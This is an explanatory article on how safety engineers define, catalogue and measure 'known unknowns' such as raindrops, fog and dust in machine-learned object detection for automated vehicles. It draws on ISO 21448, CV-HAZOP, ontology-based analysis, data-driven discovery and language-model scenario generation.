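# Known unknowns in the safety assurance of machine-learned perception

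## What a known unknown is and how it differs from an unknown unknown

An object detector takes a camera image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a label such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a rectangle marking its position. In an automated vehicle, the detector is usually a neural network that learns to recognise objects from labelled photographs rather than following hand-written rules. Suppose all of those photographs show clear weather, and the vehicle then drives into rain and a drop settles on the camera lens. The developers know well how a raindrop changes an image, but they do not know how it affects the detector, which may still find every pedestrian or may start to miss some.

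Safety engineers call a condition of this kind a known unknown. An unknown unknown is a condition that affects the detector but that none of its developers have thought of. Developers who have thought of raindrops can add them to existing photographs, or take new photographs in the rain, and then count what the detector misses. They can't run such a test for a condition they haven't thought of. The vehicle's makers still have to account for both kinds in the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. According to *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022), an assurance case has to demonstrate that the developers have identified the crucial risks, understand them well, have mitigated them, and can monitor whether the mitigations work.

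### A working definition

In a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Langford (2022) trained a detector on 6,373 street photographs from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, and tested it on 1,108 others. The detector's recall, the share of the objects present that it found, was 88%. The photographs had no raindrops on them, so this figure does not show how well the detector finds objects when there are raindrops.

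Langford calls a raindrop on the lens a known unknown for any network whose training images all show clear weather. The condition has a known appearance, in the sense that one can describe its impact on the sensor's input, and it has unknown effects on the network's behaviour. The known half takes the form of an equation:

x′ = T(g, x)

Here x is a sensor reading without the phenomenon, such as a clean photograph of a street. g, which Langford calls a context, is a set of parameter values that specifies one instance of the phenomenon. The transformation function T takes x and g and returns x′, the same photograph with that instance added. A raindrop on the lens needs four parameters. The context {x = 0.5, y = 0.5, radius = 0.1, blur = 0.02} describes a slightly blurred drop in the centre of the image with a radius of a tenth of the image. (The x inside the braces is a horizontal position,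 not the photograph.) Other phenomena fit the same scheme as long as a simulator can reproduce them. For poor light, g is a single brightness factor from 0 for a black image to 1 for the original.

Everything in the equation is known, but the detector's recall on the altered images is not. To measure it, developers use T to add the same drop, g, to every photograph in a labelled set, then run the detector on the results and compute its recall, R(g). The labels from the clean photographs still apply, because a drop on the lens does not move a pedestrian. (A drop can hide a pedestrian completely, and Langford advises leaving such images out when retraining a network.) A known unknown is a phenomenon for which the developers have T and a range of values for g but do not have R(g). For an unknown unknown, they also lack T and g, so they cannot run this test.

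R(g) is easy to compute for one drop but impractical to compute for all of them, so the effect can stay unknown even after a good deal of testing. For the KITTI photographs, Langford lets the centre of the drop lie anywhere from 0 to 1,241 pixels across and 0 to 374 pixels down, with a radius of up to 123 pixels and a blur of 9 to 18. Counted in whole pixels, that makes about 578 million different drops, each of which would need its own run over the test set. A drop's effect also can't be judged from its appearance. Langford shows this with a classifier that is right on 91% of clean test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Given a photograph of a car or of a deer, the classifier names the object correctly with one simulated drop on the picture and incorrectly with another.

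One weakness of this definition is that a phenomenon's appearance is known only as far as T reproduces it. Langford's simulated drops are round and stay still, whereas real drops can also run down the lens in streaks, depending on the wind and the curve of the glass. Real drops also gather light from outside the camera's field of view, and a procedure that starts from the finished photograph cannot reproduce that light. Langford acknowledges both simplifications and assumes that the difference between simulated and real drops is small enough to ignore. A phenomenon can therefore be a known unknown as a whole and still contain details that nobody has thought to include in g.

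### Other uses of the term

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made the phrase "known unknowns" famous at a Defense Department news briefing in February 2002. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) opens with the passage in which he used it. Rumsfeld's known unknowns are cases in which "we know there are some things we do not know". He didn't specify how much one has to know about the thing in question, and writers on automated systems have answered this question differently.

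Beggs and Tucker (2014), in *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour*, define a known unknown more strictly than Langford does. It is an event that the designers knew might happen, whose approximate form they knew, and for which they wrote software. Their example is a race between driverless cars in which another car joins late. The designers cannot say when or whether this will happen, but the program has a provision for adding a car and only needs the details. An unknown unknown is an event that the designers did not expect and for which no software exists. The raindrop on the lens of a clear-weather detector fits neither definition, because the developers expected it but have nothing in place to deal with it. An assurance case most needs a term for this kind of event, foreseen but not provided for, because further work can still change the outcome.

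In machine learning, the distinction is often instead between what a system can infer from its training examples and what it cannot. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts an unseen example as a known unknown if it is similar enough to known examples for its correct label to follow automatically from theirs. All other unseen examples are unknown unknowns. By this standard, a photograph with a simulated raindrop is a known unknown, since it keeps the label of the clean original. This only partly agrees with Langford, because the correct label is what the detector should return, while Langford's question is what it will return.

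Fern and Dietterich, in *Toward Explainable Uncertainty*, a set of slides from Oregon State University, equate known unknowns with closed worlds and unknown unknowns with open ones. In a closed world, every input belongs to one of the classes the system was trained on, and the only uncertainty is which one. In an open world, the system may have no label for an input. They tested conformal prediction in both settings, a method that uses an ordinary classifier to produce a set of labels instead of one. The user chooses a target accuracy, such as 95%. The method then scores how poorly each label fits the input, and keeps the label if at least 5% of the scores from a separate calibration set indicate a worse fit. In closed worlds this worked almost ideally, and the sets shrank to nearly one label each with fairly little data.

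To test open-world conditions, Fern and Dietterich withheld one class during training and then presented it, or showed figures from the computer game NetHack to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The only reasonable answer to such an input is the empty set, which means abstaining. In all but one case, the classifiers almost never abstained. Fern and Dietterich concluded that conformal prediction is not sufficient by itself in open worlds.

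An image with a raindrop on it fits neither the closed world nor the open world neatly. The raindrop adds no new class, because a pedestrian behind it is still a pedestrian, so the world stays closed as far as the labels are concerned. But the good closed-world results came from test data of the same kind as the training data, and a clear-weather training set contains nothing like this image. Those results therefore don't show that the method would work in rain. Langford's definition seems the most useful of these for perception in bad weather, because it depends on whether developers have a description of the condition and a measurement of its effect.

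### Known to whom?

A condition such as snow can be classified differently for an engineer, the car the engineer designs and the neural network inside the car. Madala and Do treat the three separately in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2021 conference paper. They classify a condition by whether it lies within the knowledge of a person or system, and whether that person or system has identified it. A known unknown has been identified but lies outside the available knowledge. An unknown unknown lies outside that knowledge and has not been identified. They also include the unknown known, which lies within the available knowledge but has not been identified.

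Madala and Do use snow as an example for the vehicle, but it can also be applied to the other viewpoints. The engineers know what snow is but leave it out of the training data because it seldom falls where the car will drive. Madala and Do call anything engineers know about and leave out, deliberately or not, an unknown known. Once the engineers list snow as untested and describe what it does to a camera image, they have a known unknown in Langford's sense.

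For the vehicle, an unexpected snowfall is an unknown unknown, since nothing in its training or software provides for it. This classification can change with the car's equipment. Madala and Do's example of a known unknown is a run-time monitor that detects when a network is uncertain about its input. By extension, snow would be a known unknown for a car whose monitor reacted to it. The car might also have a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and the lidar might detect a pedestrian the camera misses in the snow. If the software ranks the camera above the lidar, the car ignores the pedestrian despite having the correct information. Madala and Do classify this as an unknown known.

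The training data for the network that processes the camera images contains no images of snow, so snow is an unknown unknown for the network as well. The detector may still find the pedestrian in the snow, because networks generalise. It may also find the pedestrian in one frame and miss them in the next, which Madala and Do would again call an unknown known.

The argument is conceptual and rests on small examples like these, without measurements. Saying that a network "knows" something is also a stretch, because in practice this can only mean that the training data covered it or that the network gets it right, and one can be true without the other. The distinction is still useful for assurance. Engineers write the assurance case, so "known" and "unknown" in it refer to what the engineers know. But a recall figure describes one network, and the vehicle may perform better than that figure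 suggests if a second sensor makes up for a poor network, or worse if a bad rule for combining sensors discards a good network's detections. An argument that goes from the engineers' list to the behaviour of the car therefore has to address both the network and the vehicle.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

The car industry uses the term safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, for the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) covers these hazards in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. In a typical case, a raindrop may keep the car from seeing a pedestrian even though the camera works and the software runs as written. The causes ISO lists include a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input and to diverse environmental conditions, and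 it notes that these factors are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

The importance of rain to a vehicle depends on its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which its makers designed the automated driving system. An ODD may exclude rain, but the car still has to notice the rain and give up control or come to a safe stop, and until it does, the detector is working with drops on the lens. An ODD that includes rain describes it in fairly coarse terms. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that nobody can specify an ODD down to the level of pixels, where the combinations are practically infinite. The word "rain" in an ODD covers all of Langford's drops without distinguishing between them.

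ISO describes a chain by which a condition leads to harm. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. It does so by activating a functional insufficiency, a weakness in the specification or in the technical capability of some part. That part then produces a wrong output, which may make the vehicle behave hazardously. Abrecht and colleagues at the supplier Bosch illustrate the chain with a road sign that orders drivers to stop and that the network has never seen. The sign is the triggering condition, the weakness comes from training without similar signs, the wrong output is the failure to recognise the sign, and the hazardous behaviour is that the car does not stop. They add that if the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also means stop, the output is wrong but no hazard follows.

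The standard sorts scenarios by two questions, whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Madala and Do give the numbering, from the edition of 2019:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| **Unknown** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

The aim of the work is to enlarge Area 1 and shrink Areas 2 and 3. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) similarly describes the overall goal as improving the specification and design so that fewer hazardous scenarios, known or unknown, remain.

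Raindrops are a known unknown. The developers have thought of them, so the scenario belongs in the upper row, but they do not yet know which column it belongs in, because that depends on how a drop affects the detector and, through it, the car. Listing the scenario in Area 1 would assume that the clear-weather recall still holds. Placing it in Area 2 until someone proves otherwise is a sensible interim precaution, and can mean keeping the car out of the rain. However, this does not identify which drops cause trouble, so it gives the developers nothing to repair. A note to ISO's definition of a triggering condition allows the term "potential triggering condition" for a condition whose ability to initiate the reaction is not yet established.

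Measurement will often place some contexts of a phenomenon in Area 1 and others in Area 2. With a raindrop on the lens, for example, a small drop in the upper corner of the image may leave recall unchanged, while a large one in the middle lowers it. Even a measured fall in recall is not enough to establish a hazard, because ISO defines hazards at the level of the vehicle. The vehicle may still drive safely if the detector misses parked cars on the far side of the road, but may not if it misses the pedestrian ahead. A further argument has to show how the fall in recall affects the vehicle's safety.

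### From unknown unknown to measured condition

Conditions move between these categories as people learn about them. Madala and Do describe an automated car that hits a pedestrian in a reflective costume because none of its engineers had considered such clothing. The costume was an unknown unknown to the engineers before the collision. Afterwards it is a known unknown, because they know that it exists and roughly what went wrong, but not how shiny the fabric has to be, under what light, and at what distance for the detector to lose the person. Madala and Do say that exposed unknown unknowns mostly become known unknowns, although with enough expertise an exposed condition can become a known one immediately.

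An unknown unknown can be discovered without a collision. Experts can list conditions before the car drives anywhere, and software can detect signs that something unforeseen is happening. In Beggs and Tucker's design, a program keeps several models of its situation, such as "on the track with no cars near" and "on a collision course", and scores each between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the current data. One warning sign is that no model scores above the threshold for an adequate fit. Another is that two models fit adequately at once when the designers never considered that both could apply. Their example is a military aircraft with a new radar contact that could be hostile or civilian. Similarly, engineers may have listed rain and darkness separately without ever asking what a drop on the lens does at night under headlights.

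After the condition has a name, somebody has to describe it well enough to reproduce it. Madala and Do warn that some unknowns found on the road may be very difficult to replicate. Such a condition can remain a known unknown for years, with a name but no usable T. Once developers have a description, they can take measurements, and the result should be more specific than "sensitive to rain".

*When and How Severely* (2026) is a recent example of measuring a condition, in this case sensor noise in driving models that turn camera images and language into a planned path. The paper finds that a single noise limit of σ ≤ 50 is overly conservative for four of the six driving scenarios studied, and replaces it with a separate limit for each scenario, with a 95% confidence interval. It also records how often failures are severe, because two disturbances can cause the same average path error while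 one of them causes dangerous errors far more often. Both results go into an assurance argument under ISO 21448, whose goal is that the planner's behaviour under noise stays within the ODD in each scenario. The noise limits are part of the evidence for that goal. Developers can use these results to determine where the car may still drive and where it may not, which they could not do from a mere entry for "sensor noise" in a list of hazards.

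A condition can also become a known unknown again, because R(g) applies only to one network with one set of weights. Langford retrains networks with simulated drops on half of the training images, which changes their weights but not their structure. The description of the raindrop stays the same, but the recall figures measured on the old network no longer apply. The surroundings change as well. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which nobody foresaw when many of the data sets in use were compiled, and which a detector would generally label as pedestrians.

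### What developers can do with a known unknown

Once developers can describe a phenomenon, they can work on it in three ways. They can simulate it with a transformation function, adding thousands of different drops to existing photographs, then test and retrain the detector on the results. They can also collect real data deliberately, sending a car out in fog or dust because they know which conditions to wait for. And they can build a behaviour model, a second model that predicts from the sensor input how well the detector will perform. Langford calls it a behaviour oracle. To train one, developers use the transformation function to produce images that contain the phenomenon, then run the detector on each image to measure its performance. In operation, the behaviour model receives only the image and returns a category such as little affected, degraded or compromised, so that the vehicle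 can slow down or fall back on another sensor.

None of this works for an unknown unknown, and the methods that remain are more indirect. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* suggests using simulation to explore rare kinds of input, especially near the boundary of the class the network is learning. It also suggests a coverage argument, in which developers show that almost every case that matters for safety is either known or a known unknown, so that errors on the remainder hardly affect safety. This argument depends heavily on what "almost" means, and only statistical estimates of what remains undiscovered could make that precise. ISO 21448 has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios. According to the summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard requires developers to demonstrate that the residual risk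 from unknown scenarios meets their acceptance criteria, and to define a process for monitoring the vehicles after release. Rueß and Burton doubt that any specification can keep up with an open environment, which may contain conditions that are unknowable in advance as well as conditions that are merely unknown. They call the resulting gaps "ontological" uncertainties.

A detector of unusual inputs compares each new image with the training data and raises an alarm if the image is too different, so nobody has to foresee the condition. For unknown unknowns, this may be the only automatic protection at run time. But it measures how far an image is from the training data, while safety depends on whether the perception network's output is right. Abrecht and colleagues observe that a network may be correct on an input unlike any it has seen, although a steady supply of such inputs makes errors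 more likely. Langford's two images show the same photograph with different raindrops. Both differ from a training set without raindrops, but the classifier is right on one and wrong on the other. An alarm for unusual inputs could well go off for both, and a car that stopped for every such alarm would often stop because of harmless drops.

The opposite error also occurs. A detector may find a pedestrian in one frame and miss them in the next, in ordinary daylight and in images that no comparison with the training data would flag. A behaviour model is meant to predict the detector's performance, which is what matters, but it needs examples of the phenomenon in question, so a model trained on raindrops cannot be relied on for dust. Fern and Dietterich propose putting a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier so that only normal inputs reach it. They leave open how to choose the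 alarm threshold and whether any guarantee is possible in an open world.

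## Expert catalogues of environmental conditions and checks of training data against them

Raindrops are easy to think of, but dust behind a lorry or low sun behind a pedestrian takes more effort. Developers can list such phenomena by questioning experts systematically, following the analysis in ISO 21448, searching recorded drives or prompting language models. They then have to compare the list with the training data, because a listed phenomenon is a known unknown only if they know it is missing from that data.

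### Guide words

Chemical engineers use a procedure called HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) to find ways a plant can go wrong. Analysts divide the plant into parts, list each part's parameters, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For example, combining "more" with the pressure in a pipe leads them to ask what could raise the pressure and what would happen then. In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the procedure to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They preferred it to two other standard methods because it suits systems that analysts know little about at the start, and because the guide words prompt ideas.

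Zendel and colleagues describe vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and enters a camera, and an algorithm turns the camera's data into an answer. They treat anything that destroys information on the way as a hazard. They divide the path into seven locations: the light sources, the medium, the single object, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters, 52 in total. The medium's five are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

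There are 17 guide words. Seven are part of every HAZOP, and Zendel and colleagues adapted or added ten for space and time, such as "close or remote" and "faster or slower". Crossing 52 parameters with 17 guide words gives 884 combinations, 85 of them for the medium. At least three contributors covered each location. For every combination, a contributor tried to write down what it could mean, how it would affect the image, and how that could harm the algorithm's result. The contributors then compared and discussed their answers. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts spent a year on this. They produced 947 entries, more than the number of combinations, because one combination can have several meanings.

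An annotated copy of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* shows how combining guide words with properties of the medium can lead to fog and dust without starting from either. Combining "more" with the medium's particles gives "more particles in the medium than expected". The particles, which could be dust, smoke or fog, scatter light and make the air less transparent, and the hazard is that object recognition suffers, perhaps severely. Combining "less" with transparency gives a medium that is optically thicker than expected, so less light gets through and the lower contrast can cause mismatches. A third entry, under "as well as", covers particles about as large as the wavelength of light, which scatter it in a way the analysts call a fog effect. With larger particles, which could include snowflakes, the hazard is that the algorithm may mistake the particles themselves for objects.

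None of these entries is a context in Langford's sense, since an entry such as "more particles than expected" doesn't give a density or a size. Zendel and colleagues call an entry an informal specification for a new test case. Someone still has to write the transformation function and choose the range of parameter values.

### What existing test sets contain

Zendel and colleagues tried out the list by checking three public test sets for stereo matching, which computes distances from two photographs of the same scene taken side by side. Six experts first went through the 947 entries. They judged 552 irrelevant to the task and set aside another 106 that nobody could verify from the images alone. They then searched each test set for at least one example of each of the remaining 289.

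| Test set | Image pairs | Pairs with a marked hazard | Different hazards found, out of 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 19 | 34 |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 17 | 57 |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 62 | 76 |

Even KITTI, the largest and least controlled of the three, contained only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. Most of the hazards the experts found involved too much or too little light, surfaces without texture, or one object hiding another. Many effects of the medium, of the sensor and of several light sources together were absent from all three sets. Fog and dust act through the medium, and Zendel and colleagues had expressly included snow, fog and rain in the task. A good score on all three test sets is therefore weak evidence of how an algorithm performs in bad weather.

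Zendel and colleagues also tested whether the hazards increase errors by running six stereo algorithms on the images. They counted a pixel as wrong if its computed shift between the two photographs was off by more than two pixels. In the regions the experts had marked, the share of wrong pixels was 1.05 to 2.23 times the share in the whole image, depending on the algorithm and test set. Boxes of the same size at random positions had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the regions does not explain the difference.

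This is decent evidence that the experts can identify difficult places. It's weaker evidence for the list itself, because the experts marked the regions by eye with the list in hand and might have chosen many of the same regions without it. The KITTI figures are less reliable than the others because the true distances come from a laser scanner, and reflections and very dark surfaces disturb the scanner too. It supplied a true distance for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in the marked regions, so more of the evidence was missing where the hazards were.

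The follow-up *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) applied a tailored checklist to five datasets and ran nine algorithms on them. The frames with hazards again tended to be the difficult ones. The paper ends with a list of test cases that none of the current datasets covered. Such a list is perhaps the most practical product of the check, because a team can use it on the next recording trip.

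### The analysis in clause 7 of ISO 21448

CV-HAZOP covers computer vision in general, but a car maker has to analyse a particular vehicle. Clause 7 of ISO 21448 (2022) requires developers to identify and evaluate potential functional insufficiencies and potential triggering conditions. The clause treats planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse separately, and then requires developers to estimate whether the system's response to each condition is acceptable. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), clause 7 of the 2019 predecessor already required developers to identify events that can trigger hazardous behaviour, with poor weather as one example for sensors.

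The standard suggests several methods and leaves the choice to the developers. In *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, Conrad and Schildbach judged ten of them relevant to a motorway trajectory planner and worked through six. One was to examine the ODD line by line. Their ODD stated that all vehicles drive forwards only. They asked when this might be false and found two triggering conditions: cars that reverse in a traffic jam to let an ambulance through, and a driver on the wrong side of the motorway. They also analysed the system architecture, another of the methods, and found that gusts of side wind on a bridge could make the planner and the steering controller work against each other until the car oscillates.

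Some conditions came up under more than one method, such as merging lanes where the right of way is unclear. This overlap is mildly reassuring, although the same two people applied all the methods. Their example also assumes that perception is fully correct, so it shows how the procedure works but provides little information about fog or rain.

In perception, a single phenomenon is usually only part of a triggering condition. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a triggering condition as a combination of scenario conditions. When a detector misses an object, the combination includes the object itself and whatever helped to hide it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. A catalogue entry such as "a pedestrian in grey clothing in fog" is therefore closer to what a tester needs than "fog" alone.

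*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) proposes confirming a potential triggering condition by running tests that compare a function's performance with and without it. The tests also show the threshold at which the condition begins to affect performance. The method only works for conditions that can be expressed as parameters in a scenario description. Existing standards lack parameters for some conditions, which the paper leaves to future work.

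Teams can start from published lists. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) has an annex on perception-related critical scenarios, and the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* has one on disturbances of perception. However, Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, judged that no mature method existed for systematically identifying triggering conditions.

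### Working from an ontology

Wan proposes as a remedy an ontology, a structured vocabulary that lists kinds of things, their properties and the relations between them. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (2022), Xing, Jia and colleagues had already built two ontologies and tried the resulting list on a real vehicle.

The first ontology describes the scene. It includes objects the vehicle must recognise because it could hit them, small things it should ignore, such as leaves, and the weather, lighting and airborne particles that change the whole scene. The second covers the stages of perception, which for a lidar run from emitting the laser light, through its travel and reflection, to receiving it and recognising the target. Analysts pair each property of a scene element with each perception stage, assume the worst plausible value,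 and rate the effect. For example, an obstacle with an extremely unreflective surface gets the strongest negative rating for the intensity of the returning signal. From this they derive the condition "a carton made of low-reflective material on the road" and grade its likelihood and criticality on four-point scales.

Xing and colleagues tested an automated road sweeper that used one camera to detect pedestrians and cyclists and two lidars to detect kerbs and other obstacles. They derived 87 conditions from seven elements: pedestrians, movable obstacles, roadside structures, leaves, litter, lighting and rain. They staged 20 of these conditions on a campus road with real objects, and the sweeper behaved in an unintended way under 15 of them. Under two of the 15, it nearly hit the target and the safety driver stepped in. Six others led to risky behaviour after a wrong classification, five made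 the sweeper hesitate in front of a pedestrian, and two had harmless effects.

A list of conditions alone gives little indication of their consequences. Water drops on the camera made the sweeper hesitate, while drops on the lidar caused one of the near collisions. Fallen leaves, however, led to risky behaviour when they covered the camera, because the sweeper kept driving without being able to recognise pedestrians. Leaves over the lidar are not among the 15 conditions that had an effect. The unreflective carton is not among them either, despite its rating in the analysis.

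Fifteen of the 20 conditions had an effect, but this doesn't mean that three quarters of all 87 would, because Xing and colleagues chose the 20 as typical rather than at random. They also tested each condition with a single case, without varying the amount of water or the number of leaves. They describe converting verbal conditions into measured quantities as an open problem.

The method works better for sensors than for neural networks. An analyst can use physics to trace the effect of rain on a laser beam from stage to stage. Xing and colleagues consider such theoretical analysis impractical for the recognition algorithm, so they reason from general features such as texture, colour and shape. Their matrix would not show a weakness peculiar to one trained network, such as missing pedestrians only when a drop is at a certain place in the image.

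### Discovery from recorded data

The opposite approach starts from failures and works back to their causes. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) used it on a neural network that detects vehicles from lidar data. They recorded drives, mostly on European motorways, with four lidars on the roof of a car, and had two experts draw a diagram of what they thought causes missed objects.

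The diagram was a Bayesian network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. The experts' arrows ran from weather to road condition and illumination, from those to reflections, and from reflections to missed objects. Two further arrows ran to missed objects from occlusion (something hides part of the object) and truncation (part of it lies outside the sensor's view). The probabilities came from 80% of the data by simple counting:

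P(missed | causes) = objects missed under those causes ÷ all objects under those causes

Adee and colleagues then looked for scenes in the other 20% of the data that the diagram fit poorly. For each object, they looked up the probability the table gave the actual outcome and calculated how rare an outcome that improbable had been in the first part of the data. They flagged a scene if more than 5% of its objects were among the rarest 5%. This selected 3.68% of the test scenes on average, few enough for the experts to inspect by hand.

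In the run with the most flagged scenes, the experts suggested a new cause for 33 scenes and found none for 29. They named ten candidate causes, most often heavy traffic and vehicle dimensions, at 20 times each. Others were less obvious, such as cars on a trailer. One candidate, errors in the hand-made labels, is not an environmental condition.

A candidate passes the test if adding it to the diagram leaves fewer improbable scenes. Adee and colleagues tried three candidates for which they had labels. They accepted traffic density, which reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25%, and rejected the vehicle's activity (such as parked or moving), which increased the number by 29%. Adding the driving context, motorway or city, reduced the number by 4%, which they considered inconclusive because only 863 data points came from cities, compared with 199,645 from motorways.

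Searching the data can turn up candidate phenomena that experts with a list of guide words might never have written down, such as cars loaded on a trailer. But it can't find a phenomenon that the recordings don't contain, such as dust if the car never drove through any. Developers still depend on people to imagine the phenomena missing from the data, which are the ones that matter most here.

### Lists written by language models

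Language models are trained on a great deal of text about roads, weather and accidents, and they can propose conditions faster than nine experts working for a year. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, tested this idea on a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in the right order without hitting obstacles. They ran two language models on a laptop. One wrote scenarios from a description of the environment, the robot and its requirements, then revised them in response to criticism from the other. Each scenario then ran in a simulator. If the robot did badly, the software prompted for similar scenarios. Otherwise, it prompted for scenarios different from the recent ones.

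Two random generators served as baselines for the language models, one placing 1 to 10 obstacles and the other 5 to 10. Each approach produced 512 scenarios, and the robot attempted each scenario 50 times. It failed and collided more often in the scenarios from the language models. In the worst one, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, it collided 89 times in 50 attempts and ran out of time in 15. Each scenario comes with a description in words, so engineers can group the failures by theme into entries such as "dense clusters near the start".

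It is less clear how much of this is due to well-designed scenarios. The language models usually used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, while the random generators varied both numbers. A random generator that always used the maximum would have been a fairer comparison. The language models also covered less of the arena and tended to produce regular patterns such as circles and blocking lines, and some of their scenarios exceeded the prompt's limit of 10 obstacles. Hodge and colleagues recommend using the two approaches together, with random generation for breadth and language models for difficult cases.

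The scenarios contained obstacle layouts but no weather. The file format could also describe weather, but a scenario with fog is useful only if the simulator reproduces fog's effect on the sensor. The comparison was with random placement, so it does not show whether a language model would list more or better conditions than a group of experts.

Two other works from 2026 address related questions but do not settle this one. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool that uses language models for hazard analysis. When the tool was run with models from four vendors on systems such as automatic emergency braking, its lists of losses to be prevented agreed in substance but differed in how extensively the models enumerated them. This agreement is weak evidence that the lists are complete, since the models probably learned from much the same texts and may share the same gaps. The tool's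 analysis of its own risks lists invented safety standards and results that change from run to run, so an engineer would have to check each entry. *SAFARI* (2026) is an industrial benchmark for language models that assist with hazard analysis and risk assessment. Such analysis mostly concerns vehicle-level hazards, such as braking too late, and comes before a catalogue of weather conditions. A direct test would give experts and language models the same sensor and ODD, then stage the conditions from both lists, as Xing and colleagues did with theirs.

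The methods differ most in whether they can reach a phenomenon that no recording contains.

| Method | What people supply | Reported result | Can it find a phenomenon absent from all recordings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide words (Zendel and colleagues) | A model of the vision process and a set of guide words | 947 entries for computer vision in general | Yes, if an analyst thinks of it |
| Ontology (Xing and colleagues) | A vocabulary of scene elements and perception stages | 87 conditions for one vehicle, 15 of 20 effective in tests | Yes, if the vocabulary contains its parts |
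| Recorded data (Adee and colleagues) | Labelled drives and a first diagram of causes | 10 candidates, 1 of 3 tested accepted | No |
| Language models (Hodge and colleagues) | Written requirements and a simulator | 512 scenarios for one simulated robot | Yes, but only a simulator that reproduces it can test it |

The numbers in the third column count items that vary in specificity, so they can't be used as scores. An entry in CV-HAZOP can be as broad as "more particles than expected", while one of the 512 scenarios specifies the coordinates of every obstacle.

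### Showing that training left a phenomenon out

Once the designer has a list of phenomena, they have to check which ones the training data contain. The check begins with the operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34503 and the British specification PAS 1883 provide standard vocabularies for describing an ODD, with headings for weather, particles in the air such as fog and dust, and lighting. The same terms can be used to label the training images, which makes it easy to see when a heading has no images under it.

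Without such headings, gaps are easy to overlook. Conrad and Schildbach's ODD for the motorway planner gives limits for temperature, wind and road friction but omits fog, rainfall and darkness, so it doesn't show whether the training data for a camera on that car should include fog. Xing and colleagues' ODD for the road sweeper is more explicit. It allows daytime driving in at most light rain, and night driving with sufficient lighting. Light rain leaves drops on a lidar, so the drops involved in one of their two near collisions are a condition that the ODD permits.

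The designer then needs labels that match the entries. A label such as "rainy" for a whole image may mean a wet road, falling rain or drops on the lens, and these affect a detector differently. Labels for unusual conditions are often missing. Adee and colleagues had none for cars on a trailer or for roadworks, so they could not test those candidates. They suggest automating part of the labelling and ranking the missing labels so that people add the most important ones first.

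Inspecting the images is slower but safer than relying on labels or a dataset's reputation. When Zendel and colleagues' experts looked through KITTI, they found motion blur and windscreen reflections, which a designer who assumed the photographs were clear might not expect. They were checking test sets, but the same procedure works for training data. It can only detect phenomena that are visible in the images, so they had to set aside 106 entries.

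If there are too many images to look at, the designer can inspect a random sample. Suppose a share p of the images shows fog. The chance that n randomly chosen images all show none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. A designer who inspects 300 images and finds no fog can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fog appears in less than about 1% of the set. A training set as large as Langford's could still contain about 60 foggy photographs. The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. Neighbouring frames of a video are not independent, so it would be better to sample recorded drives whole.

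A few examples of a phenomenon are not enough to cover it. The 863 city data points in Adee and colleagues' recordings make up 0.4% of the total, and they were too few to settle whether city driving affects the detector. Recording the number of examples in an assurance case is therefore more informative than recording only that the phenomenon is present. The designer should also check how the training software alters the images. Many training programs randomly brighten, darken or blur images, so a network may have been trained on simulated poor light even though none of the stored files is dark.

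Developers who generate their own training data can identify what is missing from it much more easily. Hodge and colleagues trained their robot in a simulator with ten obstacles, all of size 1, but their test scenarios allowed sizes up to 3. They could tell that larger obstacles were missing from training without inspecting the data, because they had written the generator.

Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording in many different real situations rather than relying on test tracks or synthetic images, because real recordings also capture details that nobody has specified. This reduces the number of phenomena missing from the training data, but the designer then knows less exactly what the data contain.

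### Pretrained models

All of these checks assume that the designer has the training data. But many detectors now start from a pretrained model, a network that another organisation has trained on a large general collection of images. The designer trains it further on a much smaller set of driving scenes, and the audit covers only that set. If the set contains no fog, the designer knows that fog was missing from the second round of training, but not how many foggy images, if any, the first round included.

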